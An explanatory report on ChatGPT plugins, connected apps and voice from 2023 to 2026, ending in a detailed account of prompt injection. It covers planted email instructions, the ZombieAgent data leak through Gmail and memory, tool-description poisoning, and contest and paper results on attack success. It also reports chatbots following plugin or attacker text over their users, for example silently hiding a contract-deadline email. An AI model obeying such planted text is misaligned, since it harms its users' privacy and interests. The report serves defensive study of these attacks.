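# Plugins and voice in deployed chatbots: how they work and what they mean for safety

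## What plugins and voice add to a chatbot

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is built on a language model, a program that continues text using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. By itself, the model cannot look up today's weather, send an email or make a sound. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that launched its first add-ons, that all a language model can do out of the box is "emit text". That text may contain useful instructions, but another process has to carry them out.

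A plugin is a package that adds outside services, written instructions or both to a chatbot. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table for two on Friday. The model can write the restaurant, time and party size as a structured request, which engineers call a tool call. The request reaches a booking service only when the platform's software sends it there. The software then brings back the reply.

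Voice output turns the chatbot's answer into sound. In older systems, separate software reads the finished text aloud. Newer models take in audio and produce audio directly, so OpenAI's 2023 description fits them slightly less well. If one of these models says it will book a table, other software still has to make the booking.

### Reading, acting and speaking

Some extensions only fetch information. They can supply what a model's training data lacks, such as events after its cutoff date and the contents of the user's inbox. OpenAI's 2023 browsing plugin could send only web requests that retrieve pages, so it could not submit forms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a recent example, Healthcare Public Data, a plugin for American clinicians. It includes nine apps, which link ChatGPT to outside services, and they search clinical trials, medication information, Medicare data and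 similar public sources. All nine are read-only, and none opens a patient's chart.

An extension that only reads can still cause harm, because whatever it fetches joins the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text, for instance in a web page or an email, that makes the model follow them instead of its user or operator. Before OpenAI released its first plugins, its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email and misuse the information they received.

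Other extensions change something outside the conversation. The Apple Messages plugin, which arrived in August 2026, can search old texts and send new ones from a user's Mac. By default, it asks the user to approve the message and recipients before sending. The Coinbase plugin works with a cryptocurrency exchange, where a mistake costs money. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* warns that a chat response alone does not confirm that a trade went through, that disconnecting the plugin does not cancel a trade already submitted, and that OpenAI's support staff cannot reverse one. The first warning applies because a language model can write "Your trade is complete" whether or not the trade happened.

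A plugin that only reads data can later gain the ability to change it. In March 2026 OpenAI updated its apps for Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox, which store or organise work, and added the ability to write to these services where they support it. The apps kept their names, but existing users had to reconnect to get the new version.

Who can trigger an action has also changed. In 2023 OpenAI described plugins as acting on a user's "explicit request". Since August 2026 paying users have been able to set up tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives or someone posts in a Slack channel. A stranger's email can now start a task, though the user still writes the task and has to approve certain steps.

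Voice changes how users give a chatbot instructions and receive its answers, but it doesn't give the model new data or services. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That figure includes dictation, which only transcribes speech, so the number who hold spoken conversations must be lower.

Speech also leaves a less reliable record than typing. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* warns that transcripts are not verbatim and may not match what either side said, especially when people talk over the chatbot. This matters more when a user has asked the chatbot to send an email and later wants to check the instruction than when they have asked for a bedtime story.

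### Who controls what

The platform, here OpenAI, has the most control. It runs the model, chooses what goes into the plugin directory (the catalogue from which users install plugins) and sets the defaults, which matter because many people never change them. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that new connections to health data would follow each user's general plugin setting. If a user has not changed that setting, ChatGPT can use connected health records whenever they seem relevant without asking each time, although it still asks before a sensitive step such as emailing a training plan to somebody. OpenAI justified the decision by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow such use. That is a fair argument that the default is convenient for the majority, but it is less persuasive for the other users, who now have to find the setting to change it.

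The plugin developer writes the descriptions and instructions that the model reads, and often runs the service the plugin connects to, which OpenAI does not control. In 2023 MIT's Sloan business school told its staff and students to be careful when signing up for the third-party services behind plugins, because OpenAI had not verified them directly. OpenAI now gives a "Verified" badge to plugins from selected developers after a review, but tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own checks on privacy and security.

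Users choose which plugins to install and which accounts to connect. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* (2026), they have also been able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before any change, or only before important changes. Users mostly do not choose when a plugin is used, because ChatGPT draws on installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant to a request. In 2023, the model also chose when to use plugins, but users had to switch them on for each session and could have only three on at a time.

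OpenAI lets administrators at a company or school disable a plugin, limit it to certain roles, or install it for all members automatically. On the Enterprise plan, members can use plugins by default but cannot upload their own until an administrator allows it. These settings do not override the permissions of the outside service a plugin connects to. If an employee's account cannot open a file, a plugin connected through that account cannot open it either.

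A bystander has no account or settings. The bystander may be someone who wrote to a user whose messages ChatGPT can now search, or someone in the room during a voice conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that its current voice option, Live, may respond when people are talking to each other rather than to ChatGPT. OpenAI also keeps audio clips from these conversations for 30 days, which presumably include anyone the microphone picked up. The user can delete the chat, but a bystander may not know it exists.

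### Plugins from 2023 to 2026

Other chatbots have these additions too. Anthropic's Claude reaches outside services through "connectors", and Anthropic also created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such links that OpenAI's plugins now use. Google's Gemini can connect to Google services such as Gmail and has a spoken mode, Gemini Live. Amazon's Alexa had already been a voice assistant with third-party add-ons for years before Amazon put a large language model behind it. ChatGPT's history is the most fully documented, partly because OpenAI keeps a dated public log.

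According to that log, OpenAI released plugins on 23 March 2023 as an alpha, a trial for a small group from a waiting list. Expedia, Instacart, Slack, Wolfram and eight other companies supplied the first ones. OpenAI added two of its own, a web browser and an interpreter that ran Python code in a closed environment. On 12 May OpenAI began opening the feature to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan. VentureBeat reported that there were more than 70 third-party plugins by then.

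This second release was a beta, meaning that real users got the feature while it was still being developed. OpenAI told subscribers in a note that they would get "experimental new features, which may change during development". In July it switched off browsing, which was also in beta, because the feature sometimes reproduced the full text of a web page when a user asked for it. Browsing came back in late September.

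The first plugins lasted about a year. In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that paying users could build from instructions, extra documents and tools, and in January 2024 it opened a store for them. It then blocked new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's forum that links to the company's help page on the closure. Zapier, which had made one of the original twelve plugins, gave its customers the same final date. OpenAI's stated reason, quoted in Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, was that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins and many new features besides.

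Links to outside services continued under other names. OpenAI called these links connectors for much of 2025. In October 2025 it introduced apps, which can show their own buttons and displays inside a conversation. On 18 December it opened an app directory, renamed connectors as apps and invited developers to submit their own apps for review.

OpenAI brought back the word "plugin" in March 2026, at first only in Codex, its tool for programmers. On 9 July 2026 it replaced the app directory with the Plugin Directory, leaving existing app connections unchanged.

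In 2023, a plugin was an outside service plus a manifest, a file that described the service to the platform and the model. A plugin in 2026 can hold several apps as well as skills, which are reusable written instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. Some plugins contain only skills and do not connect to anything.

On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced a plan to retire GPTs, which had replaced the first plugins, and to give their creators a way to move to plugins. On 26 October, it stopped affected Enterprise workspaces from creating new GPTs. Anyone who built a plugin in 2023 and rebuilt it as a GPT in 2024 will now need to make a third version to keep it going.

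### Voice from 2023 to 2026

Voice also began as a beta, released on 25 September 2023 to paying users of the phone apps. Free users got it that November. In the original version, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote the reply, and a text-to-speech model read it aloud. OpenAI now describes the results as slow and stilted, with information lost between models.

Advanced Voice Mode followed in the summer of 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. It used a single model for audio input and output, which cut the delay. But it still had to wait for the user to stop speaking, which it detected by silence, so it could start talking too early if the user paused briefly to think.

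GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, it hands the work to another model in the background and keeps the conversation going. This is called delegation. OpenAI released GPT-Live with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model or product for safety.

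GPT-Live could not use plugins or connected apps when it launched (Thurrott, 2026). On 10 September, OpenAI made the model generally available to outside developers for use in their own products (OpenAI, 2026). On 23 September, eleven weeks after GPT-Live's launch, OpenAI added plugins to voice conversations in ChatGPT. Users could then ask aloud for actions in their connected accounts, although they still have to tap the screen for any action that needs approval.

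OpenAI has announced that it will retire the older modes, Advanced and Standard, on 11 December 2026 and automatically move anyone still using them to Live. Standard is the turn-by-turn option that transcribes speech before answering. The date could slip, since in 2025 OpenAI said it would retire Standard in 30 days, then kept it after users said it was special to them. Live also lacks Advanced's video and screen sharing, so some people will lose a feature unless OpenAI adds them by December.

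## How a plugin call works

Suppose that in the summer of 2023 a ChatGPT subscriber has installed a plugin from KAYAK, a travel search company, and asks ChatGPT for flights from Boston to Lisbon in September. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how such a request was handled, based on OpenAI's documentation and the files of 268 plugins listed in its store on 6 June that year, including KAYAK's.

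### A flight search in 2023

The user first enables KAYAK for the conversation. OpenAI's software then adds two things to the model's context: a description of the plugin, and a list of its endpoints, which are the addresses on KAYAK's server that accept requests. The description comes from the manifest. This is KAYAK's, shortened and with the fields in a different order:

```json
{
  "name_for_human": "KAYAK",
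  "description_for_human": "Search flights, stays & rental cars ...",
  "name_for_model": "KAYAK",
  "description_for_model": "Search flights, stays & rental cars ...",
  "api": { "type": "openapi", "url": "plugin_spec_url" }
}
```

The last line points to a longer file, the API specification, which lists each endpoint, the data it needs and the kind of reply it gives. KAYAK wrote both files. KAYAK has not yet received any part of the conversation.

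The manifest has two descriptions, one to help people browsing the store decide whether to install the plugin and one to guide when the model calls it. In OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list, the description for people is "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs". A developer could also use the model's version for guidance that would confuse people browsing the store, such as which questions the service can't answer. KAYAK used practically the same sentence for both.

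This split means a user could install a plugin based on one text while the model acted on another. The model's version was accessible, since Iqbal and colleagues could download the manifests from the store, but most users had no reason to look for it.

When the user types the request, the model decides whether it needs KAYAK by reading the plugin's description, not by checking a list of trigger words. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a platform can interpret such a description too broadly or too narrowly. KAYAK's description includes recommendations for where to go on a budget, so "Where should I spend a week in March?" might trigger a search when the user only wanted to chat.

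For the Lisbon request, the model picks the endpoint that KAYAK summarised as "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates" and fills in the fields. KAYAK wrote in its note on the origin field that the starting point "will be approximated if not specified", so the model can leave it out if the user hasn't named a city. The tool call contains Boston, Lisbon and the dates, and OpenAI's software sends it to KAYAK.

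Data leaves the platform at this step. KAYAK receives the fields it asked for, which need not include the sentence the user typed. It may also receive details the user never typed, such as their country and state, which would presumably help it estimate a missing origin. According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI required encrypted connections, allowed communication only with the plugin's own root domain, and passed on only user identifiers that expired within a day and did not carry over to another chat. KAYAK could not use such an identifier to connect this search with one from the week before, but it could connect them through a KAYAK account if the user logged in to one.

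KAYAK runs the search on its own server and returns the results, which are added to the model's context. The model interprets them and writes an answer. Users dealt with plugins directly only at a few points, such as logging in, so the user in this example learns about the search mainly from the model's answer. If the model leaves out a baggage fee or swaps two departure times, the user has to visit KAYAK's site to find out. OpenAI said at launch that it was working on showing users more clearly how and when plugins were operating.

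In this search, the model gets the destination from the user and nearly everything else from KAYAK, including what the tool does, how to call it and what flights exist. A dishonest developer, or anyone whose text ends up in a developer's reply, could therefore mislead the model.

### OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter

OpenAI gave the two plugins it ran itself much less freedom. It limited the browser to GET requests, which ask a server for whatever is at a web address, as happens when someone clicks a link. The browser could not send POST requests, which give a server data to process, such as a completed form.

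OpenAI wrote that this restriction reduces certain risks but does not eliminate them. One reason is that a web address can carry information to whoever runs the site. The browser searched through Microsoft's Bing and obeyed the files in which site owners ask automated visitors to stay out, so it sometimes produced a "click failed" message. The text it relied on could come from anyone with a website, but it showed the user which sites it had visited and cited them in its answers, so the user could open the same pages.

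GET and POST are only a rough guide to what a request does. KAYAK's flight search used POST, although looking up flights changes nothing. OpenAI told developers to add a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data, and gave POST requests as the example. A developer who applied that literally would make travellers confirm a flight search.

The code interpreter had some temporary disk space, and its session lasted as long as the conversation (up to a time limit), so later programs could build on earlier ones. Users could upload a spreadsheet and download the result. A firewall kept the programs off the internet, so a bad program could give the user a wrong answer or damage the temporary files, but it could not send the spreadsheet to anyone. OpenAI accepted that blocking internet access made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".

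Neither tool could have booked the flight to Lisbon. The user needed a third-party plugin for that, and what the plugin could do depended largely on which endpoints its developer chose to offer.

### The same search in 2026

In its 2023 launch post, OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for connecting applications to AI. It later adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the Agentic AI Foundation dates to 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI released a toolkit for building ChatGPT apps on top of MCP (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

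Under MCP, the developer runs a server that offers a list of tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the inputs the function accepts. OpenAI's developer page *MCP server* describes the sequence. ChatGPT fetches the tool list, and the model selects a tool and supplies its inputs. The server checks the request, carries it out and returns a result, which the model uses to continue. This is close to the 2023 sequence, and the developer still writes the descriptions. The bigger changes since then are in what else the model reads and how much can follow from one request.

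OpenAI says that since May 2026 ChatGPT has also read instructions that apply to a whole server. These can explain how several tools work together, whereas a tool's description explains a single tool. A travel company could use them to tell the model to search for flights before asking for a seat map.

ChatGPT received these instructions in an opening exchange between the platform and the server. The July 2026 revision of the standard removed that exchange, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), so servers that adopt the revision have to deliver their instructions another way. The revision also removed MCP's built-in sessions. A server that needs to keep information between calls now issues a reference, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool input. In the flight example, the travel company might return a reference for a set of search results, and the model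 would have to copy it correctly into the next call.

OpenAI's *Plugins — full documentation* now also requires developers to label whether each tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches outside systems. These labels are more informative than GET or POST, and ChatGPT can use them when deciding whether to ask the user for approval. But developers write the labels themselves, and OpenAI lists wrong or missing labels among the common reasons for rejecting a plugin.

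The text the model reads can also change after the user installs a plugin. In 2023 OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, ChatGPT automatically picks up changes to a developer's MCP server once the plugin is public, and eligible updates go live after automated checks. This makes it much easier for developers to fix bugs, but users may end up with a somewhat different plugin from the one they approved of.

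### Skills and the new manifest

The smallest skill in OpenAI's *Package your plugin* is a text file with a name, a one-line description and a single instruction to greet the user warmly and ask how to help. A more useful skill for travel might have the model check the user's calendar, search for flights and discard any that land after the first meeting. The skill's author could be a plugin developer, the user's employer or the user.

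A skill gives its author more influence than a 2023 plugin description did. KAYAK's description listed what KAYAK offered, while a skill can set out a whole procedure, including what the model should do with information from one service when it calls another.

The manifest has changed accordingly, and now mostly identifies the plugin and points to its other parts, such as the skills folder and the MCP server. It also holds what people see when they install the plugin, including short and long descriptions, a link to the privacy policy, and capabilities such as "Read" and "Write". The model gets most of its guidance from the tool descriptions, server instructions and skills. People and the model still get separate texts, but the model's text has grown from a sentence or two to potentially many pages, so a user who reads only the install screen sees a smaller fraction of the model's text.

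A plugin can also contain programs. For example, plugins for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can include hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as the start of a session. After a plugin is installed, Codex skips its hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them.

The same package can now serve several companies' products. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a shared format, with Google joining as a core maintainer, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). Developers could already reuse a skill or a server across products, but had to maintain separate packaging for each. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the new format as a folder with a small manifest and fixed places for skills and server settings. This saves developers repeated work, but a badly written or malicious skill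 can also reach users of many chatbots without extra work by its author.

### What the service learns and what the user sees

In 2023 KAYAK received the search fields and perhaps the user's country and state. An app in 2026 may receive more. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that an app may use relevant context from the user's conversations and, if the user has turned on ChatGPT's memory, from saved memories. In OpenAI's example, a user asks Canva, a design service, for a flyer for "my business", and Canva may learn from a memory that the business is dog walking. Apps may also see the user's IP address, device type, language settings and approximate location.

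Under OpenAI's rules, developers should request only the minimum information for the task and must not collect or reconstruct the full chat. ChatGPT may still send them relevant details. Relevance is a matter of judgement, and a person who asks for a flight to Lisbon may not expect it to include a remembered detail about their health or family.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT can also use what it finds in connected apps to inform its web searches. A hotel name from a user's email could therefore end up in a search query, even though the user never typed it.

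Developers can now show the user a result in an interactive view, such as a map or a row of cards. OpenAI recommends using one tool to fetch data and another to display it, and gives a house search as an example. The search tool can filter by city, price, and numbers of beds and baths, but not by school zone. When the user asks which homes are in the Richmond Primary School zone, the model picks the homes that appear to qualify from the search results and passes only those to the display tool.

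The user sees a set of cards, and the facts on each card can come straight from the developer's server, but the model selects which homes to show. If the model has the school boundary wrong, the cards look just as official, and the homes it wrongly left out don't appear.

Users can also see or do things in a view that the model doesn't know about. A developer can hide part of a view's contents from the model, and a button in the view can call the server directly. If a traveller taps a card to select a different flight, the model may not know unless the developer has written the view to pass that on. If the traveller then asks about "my flight", the model could answer about the wrong one.

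### Longer chains and fewer prompts

ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically, so the user doesn't have to choose one, though they still can by typing @ and its name. Event-triggered tasks can run even when the user isn't in a conversation.

These tasks rely on webhooks, which are messages that an outside service sends when something happens, so ChatGPT doesn't have to keep checking. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, the user sets up a task by describing the event and the desired response, then reviewing a trigger, a condition and a prompt. For example, the trigger could be a new Gmail message, the condition could be that it comes from an airline, and the prompt could tell ChatGPT to find alternatives if the flight has been rescheduled. Activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can also start tasks.

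A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour, or 720 times a day. A task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. Otherwise it can run many times before the user looks at any results.

OpenAI plans to let plugins supply more kinds of events. At its developer conference on 29 September 2026, it announced support for a proposed Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard for events, according to a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (2026). In the report's example, someone adds a task to a project board, and ChatGPT reads the linked documents and drafts a plan while the user is away. The details may change, since an MCP working group is responsible for specifying how servers send event notices and what they guarantee about the order in which events arrive.

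In August 2026 OpenAI extended the browser in ChatGPT Work, its mode for longer tasks, to some websites that require signing in. The user enters the password on a login screen, and OpenAI says that the model never sees it. The browser may stay signed in for later tasks. ChatGPT can therefore act on a website whose owner has never built a plugin, without a developer's tool descriptions or read-only labels to guide it.

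OpenAI currently allows plugins to sell only physical goods, and normally sends buyers to the seller's own site to pay. So our traveller would probably have to leave the plugin to buy a ticket to Lisbon.

Even so, the 2026 version of the flight search could complete several steps without the traveller. An email from the airline about a changed departure starts a task. ChatGPT reads the email, checks the calendar, searches for other flights, chooses one that fits, and drafts a message to the person meeting the traveller at the airport. It then waits for approval to send it. If the model misread the new departure time, every later step may be consistent with the wrong time, and the draft would look sensible to a traveller who checks nothing else.

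## How outside text can misdirect a chatbot that has plugins

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon has connected an email account and asks ChatGPT whether the hotel has written. The email service returns a message, which is added to the model's context. The hotel gives the check-in time and asks guests to bring a passport. The message ends with a request that AI assistants recommend the rooftop bar.

ChatGPT should pass on the check-in time and the passport request. If it also recommends the bar, the hotel has carried out a small prompt injection, and the traveller will probably assume the recommendation is ChatGPT's own. At worst, the traveller overpays for a drink. But the hotel influenced the answer without access to the traveller's ChatGPT account, and anyone who knows the traveller's email address could try the same thing.

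### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads its whole context as a single sequence of text, which includes the platform's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the hotel's email. It uses all of this text to work out what to write next. Conventional software usually keeps its commands apart from the data it processes, so typing "delete all files" into a spreadsheet cell doesn't delete anything.

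Platforms label each piece of text with its origin. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), OpenAI's paper on training models against injection, describes an "instruction hierarchy" that ranks the platform's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text returned by a tool last. However, the model has to apply this ranking itself. It learned to do so from examples and can fail on text that differs from them.

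Deleting every instruction from returned data would also remove ones the user needs, such as the request that the traveller bring a passport. Another user may tell ChatGPT to do whatever their manager asked for in this morning's email. Whether the model should follow a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the model often can't tell either from the wording alone. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that many successful injections neither looked harmful nor openly contradicted the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

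In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves text where a model will later retrieve it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this form of attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The researchers demonstrated the indirect attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in Microsoft's Edge browser, and they found that text on the page could change the chatbot's answers even when the user couldn't see that text.

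Greshake and colleagues compared retrieving untrusted text to running a stranger's program. The comparison explains the range of harms they listed, which includes data theft, fraud, slanted summaries and messages that spread from one inbox to the next. They showed that such attacks could work on real products, but did not measure how often.

### What a leak requires

An injection can leak someone's data only if the model has access to private data, reads text from an untrusted source, and can send information out. Greshake and colleagues described a personal assistant that meets all three conditions because it can look up personal data, read email, and send email.

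Outside text can make a chatbot leak private data only if the chatbot reads that text, has access to the data, and can send it out. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter ran behind a firewall that stopped it from sending data out, so a stranger's instructions in a spreadsheet could not make it leak the contents. A chatbot connected only to public medical databases may read something misleading, but it has no patient records to leak.

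An inbox meets two of the conditions at once, because it is private and anyone can write to it. Opening a web page can be enough to send private data out, even without a "send" button. A user might connect email and then allow web browsing months later, and neither step would look especially risky by itself.

Prompt injection can also do harm without leaking data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a list that looks normal and misses the deadline. A log of tool calls might reveal what happened, but few people who asked for a summary to save time would read it.

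### Risks in the 2023 plugin store

Plugin developers can also steer the model, because the descriptions they write are part of its input. In the summer of 2023, Iqbal and colleagues searched for this and other problems in the 268 plugins they had collected, plus a few later ones.

The researchers began with attacks already known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, worked out which could apply to plugins, and added new ones that arise from describing software in ordinary language. They sorted the attacks by who could harm whom. Then they read the plugins' manifests and API specifications, noting what each plugin did, whether it needed access to an account, and what data it collected. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. They revised the list whenever they found a new kind of problem or learned that an attack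 on the list couldn't happen.

The table gives the number of plugins that showed each capability. It leaves out goals for which no plugins were reported, such as two plugins secretly sharing user data. The same plugin may appear in several rows, so adding the numbers together could count it more than once.

| Possible attacker and victim | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin against user | Take over the user's computer | 2 |
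| Plugin against user | Take over an account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin against user | Collect personal or excessive data | 35 |
| Plugin against user | Manipulate the user, for example with false or self-serving recommendations | 37 |
| Plugin against user | Refuse service | 2 |
| User against plugin | Overload or crash the service | 1 |
| Plugin against platform | Take control of the chat session | 6 |
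| Plugin against platform | Put misleading material into training data | 1 |
| Platform against plugin | Divert the plugin's requests or invent its replies | 1 |
| Plugin against plugin | Take requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Plugin against plugin | Take all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin against plugin | Influence requests sent to another plugin | 2 |

Some of the most serious risks came from the access that plugins requested, not from injection. Two plugins for managing servers asked users for a way to log in. AutoInfra1 asked them to authorise its own key on their machine, and ChatSSHPlug asked for a password or private key. Users got the help they wanted, but a developer they did not know could then control their server.

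PDF Exporter, a plugin that turned conversations into documents, received the text of those conversations, which in a test by Iqbal and colleagues included login credentials. Its privacy policy stated that it did not collect personal information, but the researchers found nothing in its specification that would remove such information. Reflect Notes, another plugin that received conversations, was described as using end-to-end encryption, but in the test the text was sent unencrypted.

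Users could also get the wrong plugin, or no plugin at all. Upskillr and Scraper each appeared twice in the store, with identical files but different developers. When the researchers switched on two shopping plugins, Uniket and Tira, and asked for shoes, ChatGPT listed the same products for both. But Tira sells beauty products, and the links to its shop didn't work. The model had very likely invented Tira's reply, although the researchers couldn't rule out a fault in the plugin.

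The cases closest to prompt injection came from plugin descriptions. The description of AMZPRO, which helped sellers write Amazon product listings, included an instruction to reply in English. When the plugin was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English and kept using English for the rest of the session. According to Expedia's description, ChatGPT "ALWAYS uses Expedia plugin" for travel recommendations. When the researchers also enabled Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. Lexi Shopper's description mentioned Amazon, and ChatGPT called the plugin even when the user had asked for no third-party service.

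Expedia presumably wanted more customers, and AMZPRO's developer may just have wanted English listings. But their text affected requests the user had not directed to them, as the hotel's line about the bar did.

Iqbal and colleagues warn that these findings do not prove malice. A plugin may be risky because of a bug, careless privacy practice, a poorly defined interface, or the limits OpenAI's platform placed on developers. The researchers did not attack anyone, and they could not establish any bad intent behind the duplicate of Upskillr. Their counts also depend on their own judgement of what looked risky, and the store they studied closed in 2024.

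OpenAI thanked the researchers for the report but replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. This answer was narrow, because the largest numbers in the table concern harm to users. At least one plugin developer told the researchers that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, which alone could fix it but had not.

### ZombieAgent

In 2025 the security company Radware showed in *ZombieAgent* that an email could make ChatGPT leak data from its connected apps. The attacker emailed someone who had linked Gmail to ChatGPT. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with their email, it read the inbox, followed the instructions in the attacker's message, and sent private information to the attacker's server through web requests. The user did not have to open the email or click anything. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the data left before the user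 saw any of it.

The attacker's text came in through Gmail, which also held the private data. Radware points out that any connected service ChatGPT can read, such as Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub, can be used in both ways. Ordinary files could also carry the attacker's text if the user shared them with ChatGPT.

Radware then made the leak last beyond one conversation by using a shared file to change ChatGPT's memory, which the chatbot consulted in later chats. OpenAI had tried to stop chats from combining memory with connected apps, but its rules did not cover every order in which a chat could use them. In another demonstration, the researchers altered a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading health advice. They also showed that an attacker could collect addresses from the inbox and email those people, the kind of spread Greshake and colleagues had expected.

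Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that receives such reports for companies. Bugcrowd confirmed on 30 September that it had reproduced the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report and two days before it opened its app directory. Radware (2026) announced the discovery on 8 January. Radware sells security products and used the announcement to promote one for AI agents, so it had a reason to make the danger sound large. Bugcrowd's confirmation supports the basic finding, but Radware describes only demonstrations and mentions no real victims.

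ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that Radware found, in which text hidden in an email made ChatGPT's research mode send out data from Gmail. OpenAI patched ShadowLeak in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. OpenAI had also restricted which web addresses ChatGPT could open, to block a route that earlier attacks had used, but ZombieAgent still got data out. Blocking one route does not stop the model from following instructions in the email, so an attacker can look for another.

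### Injection through tool descriptions

Security researchers call instructions that an attacker places in a tool's metadata "tool poisoning", according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). A poisoned email works only if it reaches an inbox and the chatbot reads it, whereas a tool's description is in the model's context from the start. As AMZPRO showed, the description can influence the model even if the user never calls the tool.

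*MCPTox* (2025) measured the effect using the tools of 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average across the models and settings tested, though the models are now all at least a year old. Injection texts written for tool results worked much less well when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. Their explanation is that a tool's result is the newest text in the context when the model decides what to do next, whereas the description came earlier. A developer who has tested a model only with poisoned emails therefore cannot assume it will handle poisoned descriptions equally well.

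Connecting a chatbot to several services can increase the risk. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports tests in which an attacker controlled one MCP server. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when that server was the only one connected, and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. In most of the five-server tests, the attack also affected operations on the other servers. This is relevant to ChatGPT's 2026 plugins, which can contain several apps.

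When the same researchers told the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, the success rate of attacks that crossed from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. They report a rate of 8.7% with a change to the protocol itself, but they designed that change, so an independent test would be more convincing.

These figures show what happens once a bad description reaches the model. There is little evidence on how many servers contain one. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of a random sample of 83 servers. That is only four or five servers, so the true share could easily be much higher or lower.

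### How often injection succeeds

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition to find out how easily people could misdirect chatbots and other AI agents. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted it with support from several AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attempt placed text in one outside source, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

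About 3% of attempts succeeded. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Attempts succeeded more often when the model called tools (4.82%), the scenario closest to plugins, than when it operated a computer through its screen (3.13%) or wrote code (2.51%).

A stranger sending emails would probably succeed less often than the competitors did. The competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competitors' success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. A real attacker would have to guess which apps the user had connected and what the user would ask.

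The success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is against a persistent attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. One attempt in 200 worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For all 13 models, successes accumulated fairly steadily as people made more attempts.

When the researchers took the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model, and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked on each. Attacks that had worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones. An attacker may therefore gain more from finding one successful attack on a well-defended chatbot than from finding many on a poorly defended one.

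### Training models to resist

Adversarial training is one way to lower these rates. Developers expose a model to attacks and reward it for ignoring them. Whether the training appears to work depends heavily on the test. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker keeps revising its attacks based on how the system responds.

Nasr and colleagues applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Some of the 12 addressed prompt injection, and others addressed jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. The researchers used several kinds of automated search and held a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed against over 90% of the attacks.

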